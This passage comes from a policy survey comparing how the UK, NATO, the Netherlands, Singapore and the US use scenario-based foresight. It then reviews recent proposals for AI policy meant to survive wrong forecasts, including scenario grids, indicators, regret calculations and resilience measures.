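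The survey had also concluded that the ministry needed to get better at anticipating events. HCSS's *Anticipation* followed up by examining which instruments would help and where in the organisation they should be placed.

### Britain: five worlds and a defence review

Britain has updated its main foresight document, *Global Strategic Trends*, for more than 20 years. The UK Ministry of Defence published the seventh edition in 2024, and it looks ahead to 2055. The ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre leads the research. This edition covers six drivers of change, 22 related trends and five scenarios, which the ministry calls hypothetical pathways to a future world order. Minnich (2025) notes that this framework of five fictitious "worlds" is new to the series.

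The sixth edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2018) came with the rationale that, without such work, planners might assume a future that fits their preconceptions.

Because its findings are not government policy, Global Strategic Trends can describe futures that no minister would want to announce. But this also means that ministers can ignore it. It feeds into decisions through the defence reviews that Britain holds every four or five years. Asia Times called the 2024 edition an early milestone in the Strategic Defence Review, and the trade publication Defence Online reported that its findings would inform that review.

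Three outside reviewers, led by the former NATO secretary general George Robertson, completed the Strategic Defence Review in June 2025. The government accepted all 62 of their recommendations, but it had settled several large questions before they started, including Britain's commitment to NATO, its nuclear weapons and its support for Ukraine. The foresight could therefore affect only the remaining choices, even if those commitments performed badly in some of the five worlds. There are good reasons to exclude such commitments from a review, since an ally or an enemy might read doubt about them as weakness.

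The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025) combines the defence review with work on China, trade, supply chains and other subjects. It describes the present as "an era of radical uncertainty".

### Certainty beneath the talk of uncertainty

British governments had used similar language before. The 2010 national security strategy was titled *A Strong Britain in an Age of Uncertainty*, and the accompanying defence review was titled *Securing Britain in an Age of Uncertainty*. In *Taking uncertainty seriously* (2016), the strategy scholar Patrick Porter agrees with the review's planners that the future is uncertain, but criticises them for being very confident in their beliefs about Western power and their own foresight. They described a dangerously unpredictable world, yet assumed that they could see threats coming and prevent them.

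Those beliefs were load-bearing assumptions, in the terms of Assumption-Based Planning. If Britain can't spot distant threats early, or can't do much about them when it does, a strategy of preventing them abroad will use up money and troops without making the country safer. Porter draws on research that questions how much danger failed states pose to other countries, and on studies of whether outside intervention shortens or prolongs civil wars. A planner could have treated both the danger and the effect of intervention as open questions.

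In Britain's 2010 defence review, planners sorted 15 types of risk into three tiers by probability and potential harm. They started in May and finished in October, whereas the 1998 review had taken a year. As a result of the 2010 review, Britain retired its Harrier jump jets and the aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* early. Five months after the review ended, Britain joined an air campaign in Libya that the government had not foreseen, despite its confidence in its foresight. Britain managed from bases on land, so the surprise was not a disaster.

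Porter wants governments to check their assumptions, use their power more conservatively and insure themselves against failed predictions. He recommends classical realism, a tradition in the study of politics whose thinkers doubt how far anyone can control events, and draws especially on the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. The insurance he proposes is mainly intellectual and consists of officers and officials who can think their way through a situation nobody planned for.

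This sets Porter apart from people who rely on flexible forces. In 2011, US defence secretary Robert Gates argued for agility because Americans had "never once gotten it right" about where they would fight next. Porter regards this emphasis on flexibility as technocratic, since a government can still send a flexible force to a war it should have stayed out of.

Porter studied only one review, and a determined critic can find confident beliefs in almost any strategy, because nobody can act without some. His remedy is also harder to budget for than Danzig's adaptable equipment. But his criticism also applies outside defence. An AI strategy could begin by discussing deep uncertainty and still assume throughout that developers will cooperate or that the government's tests will detect the important risks.

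### NATO: many futures, one list of targets

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024) looks ahead to 2043. The command is the headquarters responsible for preparing NATO's forces for the future. The analysis begins from the observation that the 32 members' views of the future "do not align by default", so the alliance has to build a shared one. The Voroscope's *NATO's Strategic Foresight Analysis 2023* (2024), a contributor's account, describes more than a year of work with some 800 workshop participants. About 20 people in a reference group commented on drafts.

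*Strategic Foresight in NATO and Strategic Commands* reports that analysts identified seven drivers and developed four generic scenarios, ranging from "Fragmenting World" to "Pervasive Competition". They assumed throughout that the present attitudes of NATO's competitors will last. That may not hold for twenty years. In 2002 NATO and Russia set up a council to work together on shared security problems, and in 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But the analysts stated their assumption, so planners can ask what would happen if a competitor became friendlier or much more reckless.

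In 2022 NATO Allied Command Transformation reorganised its foresight into a two-year cycle. The command says the cycle begins with a study of trends, followed by the Future Operating Environment, a study of the military conditions that could result. Further studies then inform long-term capability development. C2COE, a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, describes the Future Operating Environment as where analysts address military problems.

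NATO uses its Defence Planning Process, which runs on a four-year cycle, to tell members what forces to provide. Ministers first agree political guidance. NATO's planners then identify the capabilities needed to carry it out, combine them in a single list, and divide them among the members as targets. NATO helps members meet their targets and checks their progress.

Without a shared list, every member could assume that another was buying the air defences. But to produce the list, planners have to reduce several futures to one set of numbers. A defence ministry that receives a target for air-defence units can't tell from the number alone whether it would be enough in all four scenarios or only one. If NATO gave members a second figure, for the most demanding scenario, a country with money to spare would know where extra forces might help. But the second figure would also give finance ministries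 an argument for treating the lower one as sufficient.

### Singapore: scenarios in the budget cycle

Singapore connects foresight to decisions more closely than the others. The government's *Conversations for the Future* traces Singapore's first experiments with scenario planning to the late 1980s. In 1995 the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister to write national scenarios and coordinate policy with other agencies. According to RSPRC, a Taiwanese research centre, the government renamed it the Strategic Policy Office in 2003 to reflect stronger links between foresight and strategy.

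Singapore's first national scenarios, from 1997, were two stories called "Hotel Singapore" and "A Home Divided". They dealt with whether citizens would stay attached to the country and to each other, whereas most early scenario planning dealt with oil prices and wars.

Scenario planning was part of Singapore's annual strategic planning and budget cycles by 2013, according to a presentation by Ng (2013), so ministries consider the scenarios when they request funding. Ethos' *Thinking About the Future* (2010), from the country's Civil Service College, credits the process with exposing hidden assumptions and teaching civil servants to ask "what if". This is the government's judgement of its own programme, and the article doesn't describe how anyone measured the effect.

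Singapore's government also learned that scenarios weren't enough. In GovInsider's *Revealed*, Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, describes three unforeseen shocks: the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the discovery of a terrorist network in Singapore in 2001 and the SARS epidemic of 2003. Since nobody can predict such events, he recommends watching for "weak signals", small signs that something may be changing. This is called horizon scanning, and the government launched a programme for it in 2004.

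The programme, Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning, gives agencies shared software for spotting threats and opportunities. Ng says it also aims to help analysts cope with too much information and to counter biases in their thinking. Brockmann (2013) interviewed the programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, in *Integrating Foresight into Policy*. The director's office, which was part of the security secretariat in the prime minister's office, reorganised the programme in 2012 into three centres, for thinking, solutions and experiments.

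In 2009 the government added a Centre for Strategic Futures, with a team of about ten people. The centre's *Foresight 2012* (2012) compares it to a think tank inside government, free to study important questions before they become urgent. The toolkit in the centre's *Foresight 2015* (2015) starts with scenarios. Planners can test a policy against each one, a method called "wind tunnelling". They can also play war games, choose signposts and set up an early warning system.

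Suppose Singapore wanted to train 10,000 programmers. Scenario writers might describe one future in which AI does most programming and another in which demand for programmers keeps growing. Testing the plan against both, which is called wind tunnelling, would show that it fails in the first. The planners could shorten the courses and decide in advance to move the money to other subjects if they see a signpost, such as junior programming vacancies falling for three quarters in a row.

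Other countries would find parts of Singapore's foresight programme hard to copy. The same party has governed since 1959, so the prime minister's office can support a programme for 30 years without an incoming rival closing it. The country is also small enough for one office to reach every ministry. But a foresight team that works so closely with a long-lasting government may find it difficult to write a scenario in which that government is the problem.

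### The United States: the report that Gabbard stopped

From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council, which produces the intelligence agencies' shared assessments, published a *Global Trends* report every four or five years. It timed the reports for the start of a presidential term. Each looked 15 to 20 years ahead, and the 2021 edition set out five scenarios for 2040. The reports had no fixed place in a budget or a defence review, so their influence depended on whether incoming officials read them.

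The council did not attach probabilities to these scenarios, which look 20 years ahead, although American intelligence analysts routinely use probabilities in other work. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 per cent and "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote the reports. The closure was one of many cuts that her office said would shrink it by more than 40 per cent and save over $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025). She also accused this group and another of injecting "partisan priorities into intelligence projects", according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025).

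The group had already drafted a 2025 edition. NOTUS's *Tulsi Gabbard Says She's Cutting Nearly Half of Her Office's Staff* reports the official finding that the draft violated "professional analytic tradecraft standards". Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, citing The New York Times, reports that former officials instead said material on the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Gabbard stopped the draft, but she could have published it with a rebuttal so that readers could judge both explanations.

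QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a critical column, points out that earlier editions identified the possibility of a global pandemic and of more international migration. This is weaker evidence for the series than it sounds, because anyone who lists enough possibilities over 20 years will get some right. A fair test would also count the possibilities that didn't happen and the events that the reports missed. A better argument for the reports is that an incoming government could read about problems its own party preferred not to discuss, although this also made them easy to resent.

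### AI as one driver among many

These bodies mostly discuss AI as part of broader technological change. The nine driving forces that the Dutch team named in 2010 include science and technology but not AI. Britain's 2024 edition of *Global Strategic Trends* covers a race for technological leadership and for control of digital standards. The article on it from Pacific Forum, an American research institute, notes that many of these technologies have military uses and gives AI as an example of the new risks.

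The Strategic Defence Review treats AI more as something to acquire. It recommends that Britain's conventional forces make much greater use of AI and autonomous systems, and that they have a digital network linking sensors to weapons by 2027. The National Security Strategy, published the same month, lists AI among the work it brings together.

Some foresight teams have adopted AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Navigating the Future* (2024) reports that the 2023 analysis used AI-assisted tools for horizon scanning. In the United States, the reorganisation that closed the Strategic Futures Group also made AI a priority in intelligence analysis, according to 6abc's *Gabbard to slash Director of National Intelligence staff by nearly 50%*. Such tools can process far more documents than a team of ten, but they may be less useful for spotting a development that few people have written about.

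A defence planner may reasonably treat AI as one of six or seven drivers, because wars, ageing populations and food supplies matter too. But this makes it hard to examine how a sudden advance in AI would affect everything else. The British government has a separate set of scenarios for this, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*. Combining those five scenarios with the defence ministry's five worlds would give 25 futures. A small team could score a policy in each combination without writing 25 stories, and look for the ones where it fails.

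The long gap between editions is also a problem. The sixth edition of *Global Strategic Trends* came out in October 2018 and wasn't replaced until September 2024, after the release of ChatGPT. A planner who used the current edition in the summer of 2024 was relying on a view of AI that was almost six years old.

### Six bodies compared

The table adds the US Defense Department to the five bodies above.

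| Body | Who writes the futures | How many, and how far ahead | Probabilities attached? | What they feed into | Provision for being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | Its own doctrine centre | Five, to 2055 | No | Defence reviews | A new edition every few years |
| NATO | Allied Command Transformation, with about 800 workshop participants | Four, to 2043 | No | Studies of future operations, long-term capability work | A two-year cycle |
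| Netherlands (2010) | Five ministries and outside researchers | Four, to 2030 | No | Four costed options for politicians | Tests against shocks |
| Singapore | Offices under the prime minister | Varies; two in 1997 | No | Annual planning and budgets | Horizon scanning, signposts, early warning |
| US National Intelligence Council (to 2025) | Strategic Futures Group | Five in 2021, to 2040 | No | Briefing for new administrations | A new edition every four or five years |
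| US Defense Department | Policy officials, Joint Staff and cost analysts | A changing set of possible wars | No; they need only be plausible | The services' budget requests | Analysts must also test cases that depart from the official one |

All six use scenarios without probabilities, but each of these governments uses probabilities in other work. Britain ranked its risks by likelihood in 2010, and American intelligence analysts have a numerical scale for likelihood.

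None of the bodies that must choose a policy relies on scenario writing alone. The Dutch tested possible forces across all their scenarios, Singapore has wind tunnelling, and the Pentagon requires its analysts to vary their assumptions. The National Intelligence Council came closest to using a single family of methods, because it described futures and left policy to others. None of the six relies only on decision-first methods either. When they test a plan, they typically use a few written futures or official cases rather than the thousands of computer-generated futures used in RDM.

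Foresight tends to have more influence when budgets depend on it, but people then have more reason to interfere with it. The US armed services bargained over the Pentagon's scenarios because money depended on them. No budgets depended on *Global Trends*, so it could more freely include unwelcome findings, but one official could also end it without disrupting any department's plans. An AI foresight team would face the same choice between influence and independence. A law requiring the team to publish on a fixed date and ministers to reply would offer some protection without letting departments negotiate the contents.

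These bodies also borrow from one another. Before writing their scenarios, the Dutch studied those of NATO, the German armed forces and the National Intelligence Council, and talked to the people who had produced them. Several countries now take part in Britain's programme. Borrowing saves work and improves the drafting, but it also makes agreement between two governments' scenarios weak evidence that either is right.

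Most of the provisions in the last column amount to rewriting the document later. That can work for population trends, which change slowly. For AI, it would leave a government using outdated scenarios for years unless someone had also chosen signposts that would prompt an early revision, as Singapore's toolkit allows.

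## Attempts to design AI policy that survives wrong forecasts

Since 2025, several researchers and former officials have tried to design AI policy that doesn't depend on a correct forecast. Most have published through RAND, and some cite or thank one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. They differ on what such a policy should do. Some look for measures that help no matter when AGI arrives, while others prepare for the worst arrival they can imagine or try to limit the damage from any arrival.

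### Policies that depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues use forecasts to build scenarios, which planners can prepare for without first agreeing how likely each one is. They then separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some.

Some policies are likely to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a method that nobody uses today, because they don't depend on a particular technology. These include building technical expertise inside government, developing the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking what AI can do, and creating forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, are based on a short timeline, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs is based on a longer one. Officials who adopt such policies should state the timeline they are assuming and arrange to revisit it.

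By this test, both waiting and licensing now depend on a date, while the testing capacity in the standby option mostly doesn't. The earliest date in that comparison is 2030, but some heads of AI laboratories forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of their preparations might not be ready by then. A government that needs three years to recruit its testers is therefore well protected if AGI arrives late or in an unexpected form, but not if it arrives early.

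Labour policy belongs partly to both groups. Governments can wait for job losses or falling wages before they start extra help, but Sarma and colleagues point out that the means of providing it must already exist. Better unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that follow a worker from job to job take years to legislate and set up. Even these might not be enough if AI automated a large share of office work at once, because comparable new jobs might not appear.

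Sarma and colleagues disclose that they drafted most of the study's text with language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus), and that human researchers directed, fact-checked and revised the work. Some of the policies would apply to the companies that make those models, which is a reason to check the reasoning carefully. However, the recommendations don't obviously favour those companies, since they include more testing by outsiders.

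### Five things to watch

Sarma and colleagues propose five indicators and link each to a question on which forecasters disagree.

| Indicator | What to measure | What progress would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that a model can't pass by memorising answers | Whether present methods can produce general reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI largely does, and its part in new lines of research | Whether AI could greatly speed up its own development |
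| Economic usefulness | Productivity at different skill levels, adoption beyond pilot projects, national statistics | How far economic change lags behind capability |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether more spending still buys more capability | Whether larger models bring diminishing returns |
| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities, as judged by the relevant agencies | Whether models are moving from knowledge to practical ability |

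They also recorded where each indicator stood in early 2026, and part of that record is already out of date. The best models were then well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In September, QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared that tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

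Sarma and colleagues say planners should reconsider a long timeline if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Leading a task may not be the same as substantially automating it, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. A government that had adopted the 50 per cent figure would therefore need to define substantial automation and find an independent way to measure it, possibly soon.

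Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers in their summary, but later warn against treating the indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what crossing one means, and that the best response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The two positions are consistent if a trigger only starts a review. But a review takes time, so a government needs to set the trigger lower than it would for an automatic response.

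As further evidence against trip wires, they note that AI has already passed professional exams and scored near the maximum on several difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. But this could equally be evidence for trip wires, because governments had mostly not committed to do anything when AI reached those milestones, so it was easy to ignore each one.

### Planning for severe cases without agreeing on the odds

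Chorev and Predd (2025) argue in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* that security leaders rarely get to choose their priorities. George W. Bush planned to reduce American commitments abroad until the September 2001 attacks. Barack Obama was trying to leave the Middle East when the Arab revolutions pulled him back, and Joe Biden wanted "stable and predictable" relations with Russia before it invaded Ukraine. In each case, officials could see many of the underlying trends but hadn't planned for the most difficult form those trends might take.

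Chorev and Predd expect AI to bring even greater disruption, perhaps during the current presidential term. They want officials, whether or not they are optimistic about AI, to examine the trade-offs they would face and identify practical steps to take now. Officials don't have to agree on the probability of a crisis before they start.

Their examples are all cases in which the crisis came. A fairer test would also count the contingency plans that nobody used and what those plans cost. Planning would probably still look worthwhile, because a written plan and a few exercises cost very little compared with a war, but this doesn't justify buying everything a plan calls for.

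RAND's *On the Geopolitics of AGI* makes a related argument. It accepts AGI as a credible possibility because assuming otherwise would risk leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI arrived. This is close to minimising regret, since wasting some research money if AGI never arrives is a smaller loss than the government having no research to work from if it does. The argument is strong for research, which is cheap, but weakens as the proposed preparation gets more expensive.

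The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a workshop where some participants favoured early precautionary planning, partly because expert forecasts had moved to earlier dates. This is a slightly awkward reason for a plan meant to survive wrong forecasts, since the dates could move back again. Participants also wanted governments to focus less on benchmark scores and more on whether AI could automate research, work alone for long periods or affect the outcome of a war.

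RAND has tested severe cases in crisis exercises. Girven, who works on them, reports 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours. In one scenario, "Two Moonshots", China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months, while an American company claims to have it already and asks the US government for immediate support. Over six runs, players repeatedly needed a credible way to check such claims, a framework for dealing with AI laboratories, quick threat analysis and the ability to act fast.

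Being able to check a company's claims would also help in mild futures. If the company is wrong or exaggerating, a government that can test its system avoids spending billions on a false alarm. The exercises can't show how likely any of this is, and players who work in government may tend to conclude that government needs more capacity. But a planner could see the need for verification from the situation itself, without running an exercise.

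### Eight worlds for American strategy

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) apply scenario planning to American AI strategy as a whole in their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems in government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds.

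| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach and secure the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a commanding lead responsibly and let safety keep up |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Prepare for AI-enabled attacks from many sources |
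| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
| 5 | Limited and uneven | Hard | Racing | Keep innovating and get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | Limited and uneven | Hard | Not racing | Focus on safety and on sharing the gains |
| 7 | Limited and uneven | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad faster than China spreads its own |
| 8 | Limited and uneven | Easy | Not racing | Make trusted systems the global default |

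Some policies help in one world and do harm in another. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them and protect models with something like military secrecy. In World 7, secrecy achieves little because China soon copies everything. They suggest that Washington might do better to publish or widely license safe versions of key systems, so that other countries build on American technology. Export controls would also help less there, and in extreme cases could be counterproductive.

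Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test every major policy against it. Officials should then look for ways to avoid disaster in the most dangerous worlds, even unlikely ones, and adjust the strategy to cope with them. This means finding out which policies work in several worlds, which the government can reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for movement along each axis and update the odds, and the government would keep a plan ready for every world.

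This is forecast-first planning with a hedge added, and the hedge matters a great deal because the base case can easily be wrong. If an official is 60 per cent confident in each of the three answers, and the answers are independent, the base case is the most likely of the eight worlds, but its probability is only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent.

The answers to the three questions probably aren't independent. Sullivan and Feldman note that China's decision to race will depend partly on how fast AI is advancing and how easy it is to catch up. Even so, it may be better to test a policy against individual questions than against whole worlds. If a secrecy rule depended only on how hard breakthroughs are to copy, the same official could ignore the other two questions and would have a 60 per cent chance of being right about that one.

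The grid can also help people find out what they disagree about. Two officials arguing over export controls may favor the same policy for any given world but be assuming different worlds. Sullivan and Feldman designed the grid for American strategy, so officials in other countries would need to change it. A government in Europe or Asia might replace the question about China with one about whether American companies will keep selling it access to their best models.

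Their grid leaves out whether a superintelligence would stay under human control. They discuss loss of control within several worlds, and say that if superintelligence came within reach, the grid might need a new axis for whether it is beneficial or dangerous. That would be late to add it. If the leading system might be uncontrollable, building it first could be the worst outcome for Washington, and that possibility would change the advice for World 1 immediately.

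### Avoiding disaster on the way to AGI

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster. They worry that countries may take enormous risks to build AGI first if they believe the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against rivals' new military uses of AI. Their strategy aims to leave leaders with as many options as possible whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

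Some attempts to design AI policy that survives wrong forecasts draw on the Cold War, when each superpower could survive a nuclear attack and still strike back, so neither had much to gain by attacking first. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* uses the same comparison to argue against "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Under MAIM, countries would deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close.

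Mazarr, a RAND researcher, considers such threats hard to believe and dangerous. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know exactly when its rival had gone too far. He proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to gather better intelligence, keep investing in AI, and prepare its infrastructure and public for attacks and accidents.

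Mazarr bases this on his own forecast that superintelligence will come from many small steps, over a fairly long period and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment gives one country total dominance. If he is wrong and a laboratory makes years of progress in weeks, promises made under the old balance of power might not hold, and there would be little time to strengthen power grids or hospitals. He says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for sudden moments, but most of the measures he lists would have to be in place beforehand.

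Keeping one option open can also close off others. Frelinger and Mueller would not restrict the pace of AI development, which keeps open the option of leading it. But fast development could remove the option of stopping to fix a safety problem before a rival catches up. A government has to decide which options it most wants to keep, and for that it needs some view of which dangers are likely.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

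Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should compete on how well they withstand AI accidents. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave no slack for catching errors. Companies are now adding AI agents, which act on their own, to systems that already fit this description. In a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies using AI, only about one in five said they had a mature way of governing such agents.

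Jackson describes four futures between human extinction and unlimited abundance. In each, AI brings large benefits, but the damage ranges from occasional small incidents to near-catastrophe. A country that adopts AI first benefits sooner, but Jackson argues that a slower country could still overtake it by reducing the damage, even by only 5 per cent.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs the leader 96, for a net gain of 4. A second country adopts it five years later, but its costs are 5 per cent lower, at 91.2, so it gains 8.8 a year. After t years, the totals are equal when

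4t = 8.8(t − 5),

which gives t ≈ 9.2. The second country moves ahead a little over nine years after the leader started. If the leader's costs were 102, it would lose 2 a year while the second country gained 3.1.

The result depends heavily on costs being close to benefits. If AI cost the leader only 20 a year, a 5 per cent saving would be worth 1, and the second country would need 405 years to catch up. Resilience also costs money, and in the first example a country that spent 4.8 a year on it would use up the saving and never catch up. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less when AI does little damage, so a finance minister would still need some idea of how much damage to expect.

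His practical suggestions are more specific than most of the others:

- Companies could limit how many actions an agent can take in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order for a part into thousands.
- Operators of power and water systems could keep the ability to run them without AI.
- Data centres could learn to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's.
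- People who let an agent manage their money could keep some in an account it can't reach.

These measures would help against many kinds of failure, including ordinary software faults. But companies may underinvest in them, because a company that takes precautions can still be harmed by a supplier that doesn't. Jackson notes that the same problem arose with American infrastructure after September 2001, and that researchers then suggested joint action by businesses. His approach also shares the main limit of Danzig's remedies for the Pentagon, which is that it cannot help a society recover from an incident that destroys it.

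### Nobody has yet run the full analysis

None of these authors tests a policy against thousands of modelled futures. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a completed RDM study of AI governance. RAND has publicised a game-theory study of when the United States and China would each do better by racing to AGI or by cooperating. That study could supply part of a model, but it doesn't test policies such as licensing or standby powers.

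Some people in the AI safety community have proposed filling the gap with a shared model, built with existing open-source software, that would generate tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to their own policies. A crisis over Taiwan shows why they think a few written scenarios aren't enough. China might blockade the island's chip exports, blockade its imports or invade. The chip factories might keep running, stand idle, be destroyed by their owners or fall into Chinese hands intact. The United States might or might not have stockpiled chips. These details alone give 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations.

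Under a more ambitious proposal, analysts would simulate developers, regulators and users as separate agents that follow their own rules and respond to one another. A search algorithm would try many policy combinations and keep those that no other combination could beat on one goal without doing worse on another. Analysts would then test these combinations against a much larger set of futures.

The second design could capture some effects that a simple equation would miss, such as one developer moving abroad because another has. But it still needs a rule for how a developer responds to a licence, and there is as little evidence for that rule as for a simple equation. Supporters of the shared model also point out that think tanks using it could all make the same mistake, that AI companies could study a public version to predict what the think tanks would do, and that think tanks may not have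 time to use it. A first study could still at least show which missing facts matter most.

### Measures that recur

Despite their different methods, the authors agree on some measures. The table lists four that recur and the conditions under which a government might regret relying on them.

| Measure | Some of its supporters | When it could disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Government ability to test AI and track its progress | Sarma and colleagues, Sullivan and Feldman, Mazarr, players in Girven's exercises | AGI arrives before the staff do, or companies hide their best systems |
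| Response plans and rehearsals | Sarma and colleagues, Chorev and Predd, Sullivan and Feldman | The real crisis is unlike any in the plans |
| Protection for infrastructure and computer networks | Jackson, Mazarr, Sullivan and Feldman in World 3 | The damage is too sudden or severe to recover from |
| Steady investment in AI research and the industry behind it | Sarma and colleagues, Mazarr, Sullivan and Feldman | Faster progress is itself the main danger |

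The last row shows why agreement doesn't prove that a measure is robust. Its supporters all write mainly about American interests and assume that the United States should stay at or near the front. Someone who expects advanced AI to escape human control could argue that public money for faster progress makes the worst future more likely.

The proposals also conflict on some important questions. Frelinger and Mueller don't want to restrict the pace of AI, whereas Sullivan and Feldman consider an agreement with China to limit development in some of their worlds. They favour secrecy in World 1 and openness in World 7. Mazarr wants the United States to reassure China through transparency but also to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, though hiding more is likely to reassure China less. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) hope to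 turn polarised arguments like these into work on concrete strategies.

Some of the agreement comes from vague wording. "Resilience" can mean a spare bank account, backup controls for a power station or a network of concealed data centres. The spare account is useful in almost any future. Concealed data centres are expensive and mainly help if a foreign power wants to attack them, so they would be largely wasted in World 6, where China isn't racing and the United States has a comfortable lead. To judge whether resilience is worth funding, a minister needs to know what it would protect, against what and at what price.

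Other measures recur because they are cheap. A government can't lose more than a measure's cost by adopting it, so a cheap measure looks safe in every future, but it may achieve very little in the dangerous ones. Suppose testing capacity alone costs 1 unit and prevents 5 units of harm if AI is dangerous, while strict licensing costs 20 and prevents 60. If AI is harmless, neither prevents anything.

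| Policy | Net result if AI is dangerous | Net result if AI is harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Testing capacity alone | 4 | −1 | 36 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | −20 | 20 |

Testing capacity comes close to being a "no-regrets" measure, but its maximum regret is 36, because a government that relied on it alone in the dangerous future would give up most of the protection that licensing offers. Licensing has the lowest maximum regret in this example, though other numbers could change that. Testing is still worth doing if there is more than a 20 per cent chance that AI is dangerous, and it could also make a later licence work better. Ministers who adopt it still face the harder decision about licensing.

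On this reading, testing capacity and crisis plans are reasonably robust first steps if someone has specified the staff, the legal access and who will act on the results. Spending on infrastructure is also fairly well justified where the same work protects against ordinary hackers and storms. Calls for general resilience or adaptability are too vague to assess.

### Does preparing for the worst also help in milder futures?

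One argument for worst-case planning is that tools built for a severe future will also be useful in an easier one. Sarma and colleagues say experience suggests this is often true. Their main comparison supports the claim in the case of testing. They argue that being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building testing facilities too early. Good testers could also find ordinary faults in AI systems that the government wants to buy.

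Restrictions, by contrast, do harm even if the danger never appears. They burden start-ups and prevent some research, and Sarma and colleagues warn that limits on openly available models could also concentrate power in a few laboratories. These harms might be acceptable in a severe future if the restrictions prevent a catastrophe, but in a mild one the country would suffer them for little or no benefit. The Pentagon had a similar problem with tanks designed for a Soviet invasion.

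Rules on secrecy and exports designed for Sullivan and Feldman's World 1 could hold back American companies in World 7, where they need to spread their systems quickly. A government that had put all its AI development into one secret national project would find it even harder to adjust. But crisis plans and the ability to verify a company's claims would still be useful.

Preparing for one worst case can also make another worse. A single, tightly guarded project might suit World 1. But Sullivan and Feldman say that in World 3, where superintelligence spreads quickly to many countries and groups, a single national champion would add little security because others would soon copy whatever it built. The government would need strong defences across the whole economy instead.

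The two conflict directly in cybersecurity. Sarma and colleagues warn that badly designed regulation could stop people from using current AI tools for defence. A rule that keeps powerful hacking models from criminals may also keep them from a hospital that wants to find vulnerabilities in its own network. OpenAI's decision to reserve GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers is one way to manage the trade-off, but a hospital benefits only if someone in that group looks for weaknesses in the software the hospital uses.

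## Evidence that scenarios or robust methods improve decisions

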